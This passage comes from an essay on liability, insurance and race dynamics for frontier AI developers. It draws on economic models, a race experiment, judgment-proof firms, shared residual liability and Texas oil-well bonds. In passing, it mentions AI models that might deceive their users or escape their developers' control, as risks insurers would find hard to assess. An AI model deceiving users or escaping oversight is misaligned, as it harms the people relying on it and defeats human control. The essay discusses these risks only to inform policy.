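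In this market, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But fiercer competition also shrinks their profits, which can reduce the total they invest in safety. The developer may invest too little because it cannot charge the agencies for the full value of a safer model.

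Tsoy then makes the developer liable for accidents as well. This gives developers and agencies more to gain from preventing accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, so they sell less and have less reason to invest in it. In the model, safety investment rises and falls with the product of two amounts. One is the gap between the most any customer would pay and the costs that safety work cannot remove. The other is the cost of accidents that safety work can prevent.

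Suppose the first amount is $50 and the second is $2, so their product is 100. If liability adds $5 of unavoidable accident costs and $1 of preventable ones, the amounts become $45 and $3. Their product rises to 135, and investment rises. If liability instead adds $10 of unavoidable costs and 20 cents of preventable ones, the amounts become $40 and $2.20. Their product falls to 88, and investment falls. Developer liability therefore works best for accidents that developers know how to prevent.

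If a legislature merely moved existing liability from the agencies to the developer, safety investment would not change. The developer would raise its fees to cover the damages, and the agencies would pay more for the model but less to victims. This result supports Ball's view that companies can divide some risks by contract. The result does not apply when strangers currently bear the loss, because making a developer compensate them would create a new cost for the industry.

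Tsoy's model includes neither catastrophes nor a race to release first. An extension with several developers changes their fees but not how much they invest in safety. Adding a prize for releasing first could change that result, because safety work that delayed a release would lower the developer's chance of winning.

Other industries also reward companies for reaching the market early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, ask why the race to market does not lead drug companies to sell unsafe medicines. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers have together made safety failures expensive. The same pressures exist in AI but appear to be weaker, and the three argue that competition would still reduce care somewhat even with all these pressures in place.

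Askell and colleagues assume that AI developers gain at least moderately from being first. A leader can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. But a follower can use what the leader has discovered, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If they do in AI, a company gains little by hurrying, and ordinary damages are more likely to make it careful.

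### Models of the AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Askell and colleagues explain that a company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its own position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their safety work too. This could continue until winning was barely worthwhile, with the companies in much the same order as before but making more dangerous products.

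Economists have since studied what speeds up such races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes two other models from the same year. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely only if the risk is low, and holding back is harder if they can hide how capable their systems are.

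Neither finding concerns damages. But Fudenberg and Koh's result plausibly suggests that damages could help end a race, as a higher risk does, because they would make a disaster costlier to the companies. This would work only if the companies could pay, and hidden capabilities would still make each company suspicious of the other.

Gan's own model separates three reasons for hurrying. It covers three developers during the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three.

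Gan measures the danger as hazard, which adds up over time. For example, a hazard of 1 point a month for a year makes a catastrophe about 11% likely. A racing developer will delay another month only if the delay removes at least 8.25 points of hazard. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, because profits are worth less the later they arrive. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, since each developer counts only its own third of what the industry would lose. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, because a month's lead improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

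The general formula for the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half the industry's value and a κ of 0.075. At that value of κ, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

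If a common rule set the pace for all three developers, one of them would still win the prize, so the industry would gain nothing from the contest. It would accept another month's delay for only 0.25 points of hazard. Gan also works out what would happen if only one of the other two pressures disappeared:

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on more capable models | Chance of catastrophe |
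|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25 points | 50% | 75% |
| Race, but each developer counts the loss to all three | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, while the same progress takes 69 months under the common rule. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capabilities, then chose the κ that produces this result. The model therefore cannot show that the contest is strong in reality, only that impatience and shared risk alone could not explain such a fast race.

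The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains on average 44% of the extra risk that racing creates, compared with 65% in the main scenario. Gan reports averages because the contest and the hazard externality make each other worse, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first.

Gan does not include liability, but the table allows a rough estimate of its effect. If each developer had to pay for the losses that its catastrophe would cause the other two, it would count the loss to all three, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. That is still far above the 6% under the common rule.

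A developer would also owe damages to the public, which could slow it further. To match the common rule, a catastrophe would have to cost the developer about 33 times what the company stood to gain (8.25 / 0.25). No company could pay that much, and none would survive the catastrophe in Gan's model, so developers would have to pay for their liability beforehand, as Weil proposes.

Gan's results also suggest that it matters whether courts consider a developer's speed. In the main scenario, developers spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If they all had to spend 25%, they would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. If they also had to keep to a common speed limit, it would be about 4%. Most of the danger might therefore remain if courts applying a negligence rule required more safety work but never considered whether a developer moved too fast.

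Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they don't change how much each developer gains from getting ahead.

Gan finds that complete openness would end the race. If every developer published all its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In Weil's example, by contrast, Meta's open release makes OpenAI hurry. Both could be right, because Gan's result requires everyone to publish everything immediately. Real developers publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

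Slowing the race, like delaying a single release, helps only if people learn something in the meantime. In Gan's model, even a common rule would not slow developers if safety research made no progress.

### People in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave when a risky choice helps them win. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race.

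In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them slightly more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 60% in one version and 90% in another. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance in the first version and a 45% chance in the second.

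Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both versions of the experiment, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted beforehand that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behavior either.

The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, where players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. A large reduction in risk seems to have made people somewhat more reckless, but raising an already high risk had no detectable effect. They recruited 471 people in all, and these figures come from the 338 they could analyze, in 172 pairs.

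The rules may explain part of this result. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would expect about £1.18 each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that small lead would be enough to win the whole prize, and the player would face only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% version. The player's expected earnings would rise to about £1.99. A high maximum penalty therefore did little to discourage occasional unsafe choices.

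Fernández Domingos and Han then ran exploratory analyses, which they had not planned in advance, so the findings are less reliable. The clearest finding is that people copied their rivals. If a rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. In the two-company example, each company also does best by matching the other when damages are between $2.2tn and $3.3tn, so one company's recklessness can spread to its rival.

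The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind seemed more likely to choose unsafe development, but the pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113; the usual threshold is 0.05). In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and of falling behind both narrowly missed that threshold. The game also cannot show what caused what, because each choice depended on everything both players had done before.

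The experiment did not test liability, which Fernández Domingos and Han mention as a subject for future work. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas damages make a company pay for harm to others. Players also could not lose more than they had earned in the race, so they were more like companies that can go bankrupt than companies that pay for all the harm they cause. And people playing for a few pounds may behave differently from a board of directors advised by lawyers. The experiment therefore offers only modest support for the idea that larger penalties become less effective in a race.

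### Rivals beyond the courts' reach

This assumes that every competitor faces the same law. Suppose instead that one of the two companies in the earlier example is abroad and courts can't make it pay. The foreign company owes nothing, so it goes fast. If the domestic company would have to pay $1tn for a disaster, it goes fast too.

If the harm were $5tn and the domestic company could pay in full, it would be careful, but the foreign company would win 80% of the time. The chance of a disaster would be 1.7%, compared with 2% if both went fast and 0.5% if both were careful. Liability for one company would reduce the risk only a fifth as much as caution by both.

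Gan finds something similar when one of three developers slows to the common rule's pace. Its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. All three developers in the model are in the same country, but a foreign developer that the law could not reach would have at least as much reason to keep going.

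National licensing has the same weakness. If a license forced the domestic company to be careful and the foreign company needed no license, the chance of a disaster would again be 1.7%. The domestic company's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 20%, which is a serious drawback if its government thinks the foreign company would use the technology badly.

Askell and colleagues warn that AI developers can relocate fairly easily, so strict rules in one country might lead other countries to attract them with weaker rules. They add that competition between governments has sometimes led to stronger regulation instead. A company that moves abroad to escape lawsuits might still be liable for harm in the countries where it sells its products.

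A government has some power over foreign developers because it controls access to customers in its country. A court may be able to seize the local assets of a company that refuses to pay, and a regulator can keep the company's model off the market. Suppose the domestic company's government would ban the foreign company's model if it were built fast, and the ban would halve the foreign company's $100bn prize. If the domestic company is careful, the foreign company would expect $40bn from going fast and $50bn from being careful, so it would be careful too.

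This only works if regulators can tell how a foreign company built its model. It also gives them no power over a military laboratory, or over a developer that earns its money elsewhere. Such a developer's model could still help criminals attack a hospital in a country where nobody had bought it. The hospital could sue, but it might have to collect any damages in the developer's own country, whose courts might not cooperate. A licensing authority could not have stopped the developer from building the model either, unless the two governments had agreed on common rules and a way to check that developers obeyed them.

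## When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A domestic developer can't ignore a court's judgment, as a foreign one may be able to, but it may not have enough money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident like one that does $30,000 of harm, because he loses $30,000 either way. The victim bears the other $70,000, which gives the person no added reason to be careful.

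### Too little care and too many risky projects

Companies with limited assets have the same problem. Suppose a disaster would do $1tn of harm, and its probability is $1m divided by what the developer spends on care. Spending $100m leaves a 1% chance of disaster, and spending $1bn leaves 0.1%. Spending $1bn minimizes the combined cost of care and expected harm, so assume a court applying a negligence rule would require that amount.

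| Developer's assets | Spending and chance of disaster under strict liability | Spending and chance of disaster under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $100m; 1% | $100m; 1% |
| $40bn | $200m; 0.5% | $200m; 0.5% |
| $360bn | $600m; 0.17% | $1bn; 0.1% |
| $1tn | $1bn; 0.1% | $1bn; 0.1% |

Under strict liability, a developer with $40bn spends a fifth of the ideal amount, so a disaster is five times as likely as it should be. Spending rises gradually with assets and reaches the ideal only when the developer could pay for the whole disaster. Under negligence, spending $1bn frees the developer from liability, which is worthwhile if its assets exceed $250bn. Shavell proves that this difference between the rules is general. Some injurers who could not pay for all the harm still take ideal care under negligence, but the poorest ignore the court's standard.

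Limited assets also encourage companies to start projects they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm. Similarly, the developer with $40bn would build a model that earned it $1bn, because under strict liability it expects to spend only $400m on care and damages. The true cost, including harm to victims who would never be compensated, is $5.2bn.

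In 1990, the economist Randolph Beard pointed out an exception. If an accident bankrupts a company, it loses all its remaining money, including whatever it saved by neglecting safety. If the chance of an accident is 20%, a dollar spent on care costs the owners only 80 cents on average, because they would have lost that dollar anyway one time in five. In theory, a poor company might even spend too much on care.

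Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, observes that Beard's exception hardly matters for rare catastrophes. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, a dollar of care costs the owners 99.9 cents, while a developer with $40bn still ignores 96% of the harm in a $1tn disaster. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, by van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), casts doubt on the exception even for frequent accidents. They argue that owners would pay themselves any spare money as dividends instead of leaving it in a company that might go bankrupt, so each dollar spent on care would cost them a full dollar in dividends.

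Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, some shipping companies prepared to put each tanker into a separate company with few other assets. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Because the comparison starts ten years before the law, it doesn't show how much of the increase the law caused. An AI developer could do something similar by training its riskiest models in a subsidiary that rented its chips and owned almost nothing. A law that made developers pay more would therefore have to hold parent companies liable for harm their subsidiaries cause.

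### Why negligence can deter more than strict liability

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. He imagines a developer worth less than $1tn that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the considerably more profitable one would cause $5tn of damage rather than $1tn.

Suppose a developer is worth $500bn and would earn an extra $2bn from the more dangerous of two releases. Under strict liability, it has a 1% chance of losing everything whichever release it chooses, so its expected loss is $5bn either way. It therefore chooses the more dangerous release, which adds $40bn of expected harm for $2bn of extra profit.

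Under negligence, the developer might keep its $500bn after a disaster if it had chosen the safer release. If a jury would excuse that choice half the time but would always find the more dangerous release negligent, the developer's expected loss is $2.5bn for the safer release and $5bn for the other. The developer chooses the safer release because the $2.5bn reduction in expected loss is more than the extra $2bn it would earn from the more dangerous one.

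Strict liability still rewards a developer for making a disaster less likely. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would save this developer $2.5bn in expected damages. But strict liability does not reward precautions that would limit a disaster once it began, such as releasing a model to fewer users, if the remaining harm would still bankrupt the company.

Ramakrishnan's second example shows that negligence has limits too. A developer with $5bn of assets has a 2% risk of causing $200bn of harm. It can reduce the risk to 1% for $10m, to 0.5% for $50m, or to 0.1% for $200m. The $200m package is best for society, and Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant reason to adopt either of the stronger packages.

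On these figures, he is right only about the $50m package. With the $10m package, the developer expects to lose $50m to lawsuits, for a total cost of $60m. It would rather spend $50m if a court would then excuse it, but it would not spend $200m. If courts insisted on the $200m package, the developer would therefore choose the $10m one. Accepting the $50m package would halve the remaining risk, but judges would find it hard to adopt that lower standard openly, since it would mean excusing a company because it was too poor to be deterred.

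Ramakrishnan also thinks a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence than strict liability does. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell executives that following best practices for testing and safeguards might save the company from bankruptcy. Lawyers can't make that argument under strict liability, so executives and programmers who may worry less about risk would make more of the decisions.

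This argument depends on juries excusing careful developers after a catastrophe. A jury that had seen $1tn of damage might conclude that any company responsible for it must have been careless. If developers expected that, a negligence rule would deter them no better than strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that a negligence rule only reduces the problem, because courts make mistakes and their decisions are hard to predict.

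His argument therefore weakens Weil's case for strict liability only where the harm would bankrupt the developer. For smaller accidents, strict liability still makes a developer consider the harm from releasing a model a month too soon, even if no jury would call that careless. A legislature could combine the two rules by making developers strictly liable for the first $50bn of harm, for example, and liable for the rest only if they were careless. A company worth $500bn would then have a reason to be careful, because it would survive a disaster if it had been.

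But neither rule may be strong enough in a race. A developer worth $500bn can save at most $5bn by avoiding a 1% chance of ruin. In the earlier two-company race, going fast raised a company's chance of winning $100bn by 30 percentage points, which was worth $30bn.

### Gambling after a disaster

Ramakrishnan's term for racing harder to escape ruinous claims is a gamble for resurrection.

For example, a developer with $100bn might be awaiting trial over a disaster for which it is certain to owe $300bn. If it works cautiously until the trial, it will earn another $30bn, and the victims will take all $130bn. If it rushes out a much more powerful model, it has a 10% chance of earning $250bn and will otherwise earn nothing. Success would leave the owners with $50bn after paying the victims, so rushing is worth $5bn to them on average, while caution is worth nothing. Rushing is worse overall, since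 it earns only $25bn on average and might cause a second disaster. But a second disaster would cost the owners almost nothing, because they already expect to lose everything.

A negligence rule makes the gamble less attractive because the company might win the trial and keep its money. In this example, the owners prefer caution if they think they are more likely to win than lose. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer might fear that further recklessness would prejudice the jury against it.

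A developer that expects a government bailout has less to fear from bankruptcy, so it may be careless from the start. Its executives may still gamble to avoid needing a bailout, because they could lose their jobs, shares and influence even if the government saved the company.

Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer in this position, so this prediction rests on theory about how failing companies behave. An authority that could suspend a developer's training after a serious accident would prevent the gamble, whereas a court might take years to decide who owed what.

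### What developers could pay

In 2025, Trout considered whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20bn. He chose that figure because it seems to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have paid it, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The startups were much less secure. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60bn, but its revenue was running at only about $2bn a year. OpenAI was valued at $300bn but lost an estimated $5bn in 2024 on revenue of $3.7bn. Most of the startups' value lay in software, reputation and staff. Creditors can't seize staff, who are free under California law to join a rival. Trout thought xAI was safer because it had a large supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374bn. But shareholders don't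 normally have to pay a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to put more of it into xAI.

Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might still be able to pay a $20bn bill by raising more money, but only if the accident didn't scare off their investors. He expected the startups' fortunes to vary widely, so each might end up able to pay such a bill easily or fall far short.

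Much larger disasters are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125bn of damage and that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16tn. A company the size of Alphabet might survive a bill as large as Katrina's, but no company could pay $16tn.

A company's valuation also overstates what victims could collect, because it depends on profits the company has yet to earn. If a disaster led governments to ban its models, a company worth $500bn might be worth $50bn by the time of the trial. The owners would lose $450bn whether or not anybody sued, and victims could collect at most the remaining $50bn.

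Insurance adds little to what victims could collect. Large companies usually buy liability cover in layers, and Trout reports that each layer often provides only $5m to $15m. Few policies mention AI, but insurance brokers expect existing ones to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false information or copyright violations. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, so insurers have had a reason to clarify their wording. By late 2025, more insurers were excluding AI losses, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

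Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before those changes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on each claim. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1tn, so one $1tn disaster would use up nearly all of it.

Trout concludes, to his surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, and it concerns accidents much smaller than the worst that people fear. Still, it suggests that even if a proposal for solving the judgment-proof problem made developers pay for more of the harm, they might still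 find racing worth the money.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Companies that can't pay for the harm they might do have little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of liability insurance, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that somebody else would otherwise bear. That is why Weil and Trout want the government to make developers buy insurance.

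An insurance premium makes a company pay for some of the risk in advance, while it still has money. Shavell's 2005 article gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1m of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000. A precaution that reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth only $100 to him without insurance, but it would cut his premium by $500.

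Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can tell whether the policyholder took them. If it can't, the premium stays the same however careless the policyholder is, and insurance makes him less careful because somebody else pays for his accidents. An AI insurer could check how well a developer guards its servers, but it would be much harder to check whether a new model might deceive its users, since nobody has a reliable test for that.

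The premium would also be too small to stop a race. In the two-company race, a fast winner had a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careful winner had a 0.5% chance. For $20bn of cover, a fair premium would be $400m for the fast winner and $100m for the careful one. A company would save $300m by being careful but give up an advantage worth $30bn.

An insurer could have more effect by refusing to cover a reckless developer at any price. If the law forbade uninsured development, refusal would stop the project, much as denying a license would. But insurers compete with each other, and one that wanted more business might accept developers that others had refused. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages the industry to form a single specialized insurer. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned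 and controlled itself. This arrangement could still work in a race if the insurer was strict, because every domestic developer would face the same conditions. The insurer's staff would then have to judge which models were too dangerous to build, as a licensing authority would.

A legislature could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't see how much care people take, because it doesn't transfer the cost of accidents to anyone else. In his model, the requirement mainly excludes the people with the least to lose, who would otherwise take the least care. It also excludes some people whose activities would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is lower than the harm an accident might cause.

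For frontier AI, a minimum of $100bn would exclude small startups and leave a handful of very large companies. That might slow the race a little, since speed can matter less when there are fewer competitors. It would also prevent poorer companies from gaining an unfair price advantage. If two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a $1tn disaster, one with $1tn of assets expects to pay $10bn, while one with $20bn expects to pay only $200m and can therefore charge customers less despite posing the same danger.

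But a minimum would not slow the companies that remained, because all of them would meet it and each would still gain by finishing first. Requiring them to hold the money in cash might do more, because they could not spend it on chips. This would mainly hurt the startups, since Alphabet and Microsoft could replace the money with funds from their other businesses.

### A mutual or a government insurer

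Trout would prefer the single insurer to be a mutual, owned by its customers, who pay for one another's losses. Developers know more about frontier AI than ordinary insurers do, and members of a mutual would have a financial reason to use that knowledge to inspect each other. A mutual could also fund safety research that no member would pay for alone.

A mutual might do better in a race than an ordinary insurer because it could bind all its members to the same rules. The companies in the two-company race would earn more if both were careful, and they go fast only because neither can trust the other. A mutual that could inspect them, and expel a member that broke the rules, would give them a reason to trust each other. The law would have to require companies to join, since one that stayed outside could race ahead while the members held back. The mutual might also use its rules to keep out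 new competitors, so an independent body would have to supervise it.

No mutual insurer could hold enough money to cover a $16tn disaster. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure such risks itself and charge each developer according to the danger it poses. Extinction would leave no one to pay, but the premium would still act as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the revenue on safety.

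A developer can't avoid a premium by going bankrupt later, as it can with damages. The premium for a 2% chance of a $5tn disaster would be $100bn, paid in advance, even if the developer could pay only $200bn afterwards. The government could also charge for speed directly. In the two-company race, an extra charge of more than $30bn for any company that went fast would make both careful, whether or not they trusted each other.

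Setting the price would be difficult, because experts would disagree about the danger as widely as they would before one of Weil's juries. Governments have struggled to price much easier risks. Trout notes that the federal flood insurance program has had trouble with pricing, even though floods are common, and that the federal programs for terrorism and nuclear accidents have charged essentially flat rates. A flat rate gives a developer no reason to be careful. Politicians who wanted their country to win the AI race would also have a reason to keep premiums low.

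### Directors' own money

Another proposal is to make a company's directors pay for a disaster from their own fortunes. In the version of the two-company race where the winner can pay only $200bn for one, going fast against a careful rival raises a company's expected profit by about $27bn and its chance of causing a disaster from 0.25% to 1.6%. A director who owned 0.1% of the company would expect to gain about $27m from going fast. If she would lose her entire $500m fortune after a disaster, the added risk would cost her less than $7m on average.

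She might still choose caution, because most people dislike a small chance of ruin more than these averages suggest. But companies usually buy their directors insurance against legal claims and promise to reimburse them, so the law would have to forbid both.

Ramakrishnan's proposals are narrower. One would make directors liable for failing to hire independent auditors. Directors could avoid this liability by hiring some, which would improve inspections without slowing the company down. Another would make directors liable for omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used. This suits a race better, because once one company adopted a precaution, directors elsewhere would be afraid to omit it, and the first company would not stay at a disadvantage for long. But this liability would not cover precautions that no company had adopted, which may often include delaying a release.

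### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that other developers pay whatever the company at fault cannot. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state associations that make insurers cover a failed insurer's unpaid claims. Riskier developers would pay larger shares. Friedman suggests estimating risk with a formula based on computing power and AI revenue, much as American deposit insurance charges banks according to a formula.

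For example, suppose each of five developers could pay $200bn and one of them causes a $1tn disaster. Each of the five pays $200bn, so the victims recover everything. If the chance of the disaster was 1%, each of the other four faced an expected loss of $2bn from a rival's project and therefore had a reason to make that project safer.

The scheme doesn't change the incentive to be careful for the company running the project, which loses $200bn with or without it. Friedman thinks that making rivals pay only after the company at fault has run out of money is probably the cleanest way to stop it from becoming more careless. He also considers making rivals pay sooner, above a fixed sum, because it might be better to keep some companies in business, such as one close to a breakthrough in safety. That could weaken the company's own reason to be careful, so he suggests treating the money as a loan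 that it must repay. Under either arrangement, most of any improvement in safety has to come from pressure by rivals.

They may not apply enough of it. Suppose that inspecting the dangerous project would cost $1.5bn and cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Each of the other four would save $1bn, so the inspection is worth $4bn to them together, but none would pay for it alone and each would prefer to let the others pay. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals or sign safety agreements, which could divide the cost. He points out that large American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients. Developers could also share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems, since the tools are cheap to copy and would reduce everybody's liability.

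Shared liability would make agreements to be careful more valuable but no easier to keep. In the two-company race where each company can pay only $200bn, such an agreement is normally worth $1.5bn to each. It would be worth $3bn if the loser also had to pay up to $200bn for the winner's disaster. But a company that secretly broke the agreement would gain about $27bn with or without shared liability. Shared liability would give each company slightly more reason to try to win, because losing would no longer protect it from paying for a disaster.

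The agreement would therefore need inspectors who could catch cheating. Friedman argues that developers could monitor one another better than officials could because they have more expertise and can act faster. But developers also have strong reasons to keep secrets, since an engineer who inspected a rival's unreleased model might learn how to copy it. A trailing company might also exaggerate a danger to slow the leader down. Independent auditors could reduce both problems if every developer trusted them and gave them full access.

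Antitrust law is another obstacle. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, but he would include an explicit exemption in the statute to remove doubt. An exemption for sharing tools and audits would be fairly easy to justify, but most of the race would continue because companies could still compete on speed. An exemption that let them agree on how fast to release models would be harder to justify, because they could use the same agreement to keep prices high.

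The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive to be careful. A company with a lot of computing power and excellent safeguards might owe more than a smaller, reckless one. It could reduce its share by shrinking, but not by improving its safeguards unless the formula measured them.

Finally, the scheme could let one company's disaster bankrupt the whole industry. After a $5tn disaster, all five developers in the example would owe everything they had, including the careful ones. While the courts worked out each company's share, all five might gamble on a powerful new model to save themselves. A limit on each rival's share would prevent this, but it would again leave more of the harm uncompensated and give developers less reason to watch one another.

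## What other industries show

Some of the best evidence that companies change their behavior when they have to pay comes from Texas, where thousands of small firms pump oil and gas. A neglected well can pollute groundwater, so its owner must plug it with cement once it stops producing. If the owner goes out of business first, the state has to plug the "orphan well" with public money. Fines did little to prevent orphan wells. In 2001 and 2002, Texas collected only a third of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas producers, mainly because many of them had closed and had no assets.

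### Bonds for oil and gas wells

In June 2001, the Texas legislature required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Until then, a producer with a good record could pay $100 a year instead. Nearly all producers bought their bonds from insurers, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if a producer closed and left environmental damage behind.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what the new rule did. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating license, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already needed a bond with similar companies whose turn had not yet come. The smallest producers left the industry in large numbers, while the largest hardly noticed, according to figures in Boomhower's online appendix:

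| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule took effect | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule itself drove out an extra 5–7% of producers. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Departing companies left behind about 3 orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69%.

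The environmental results are less certain than those on closures. Accidents are too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower compared several years before the rule with several years after it, and something else might have changed during that time. But Texas's other new oil and gas rules at the time were mostly procedural, and blowouts still fell by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) also points out that large drillers' violations showed no meaningful change. If a general improvement in drilling had caused the decline, large companies should have improved too. They could already pay for the damage they did, so a bond gave them little new reason to be careful.

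The rule drove out the worst companies, but most of the improvement probably came from companies changing how they worked. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, found that the companies that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed. But blowouts fell by 62% even among the companies that stayed, compared with 67% across the whole industry.

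Insurers gave producers a reason to change by charging risky companies more. A typical annual premium was 1–2.5% of the bond's value, but a company with weak finances or a bad safety record could pay more than 10–15%. A producer with five wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, which would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

These results support Weil's and Trout's proposals to make AI developers buy insurance, at least for third-party harm. But Texas made liability work through licensing as well as lawsuits, by refusing to renew the license of any producer without a bond. Insurers also had decades of experience with leaking wells, but they have none with AI systems that escape their developers' control.

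The sums were also small. A company with 100 wells needed a bond of $250,000, or $2,500 a well. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so such a company could still leave the state with a bill of millions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that federal bonds averaged $2,122 a well in 2018, down slightly from ten years earlier. A government that required AI developers to carry insurance might also let the required sum fall behind the danger.

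Companies also avoided paying by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that owners often sell their least valuable wells to companies that are worth little. These wells produce about as much as similar wells that were not sold, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

### Risky work in small companies

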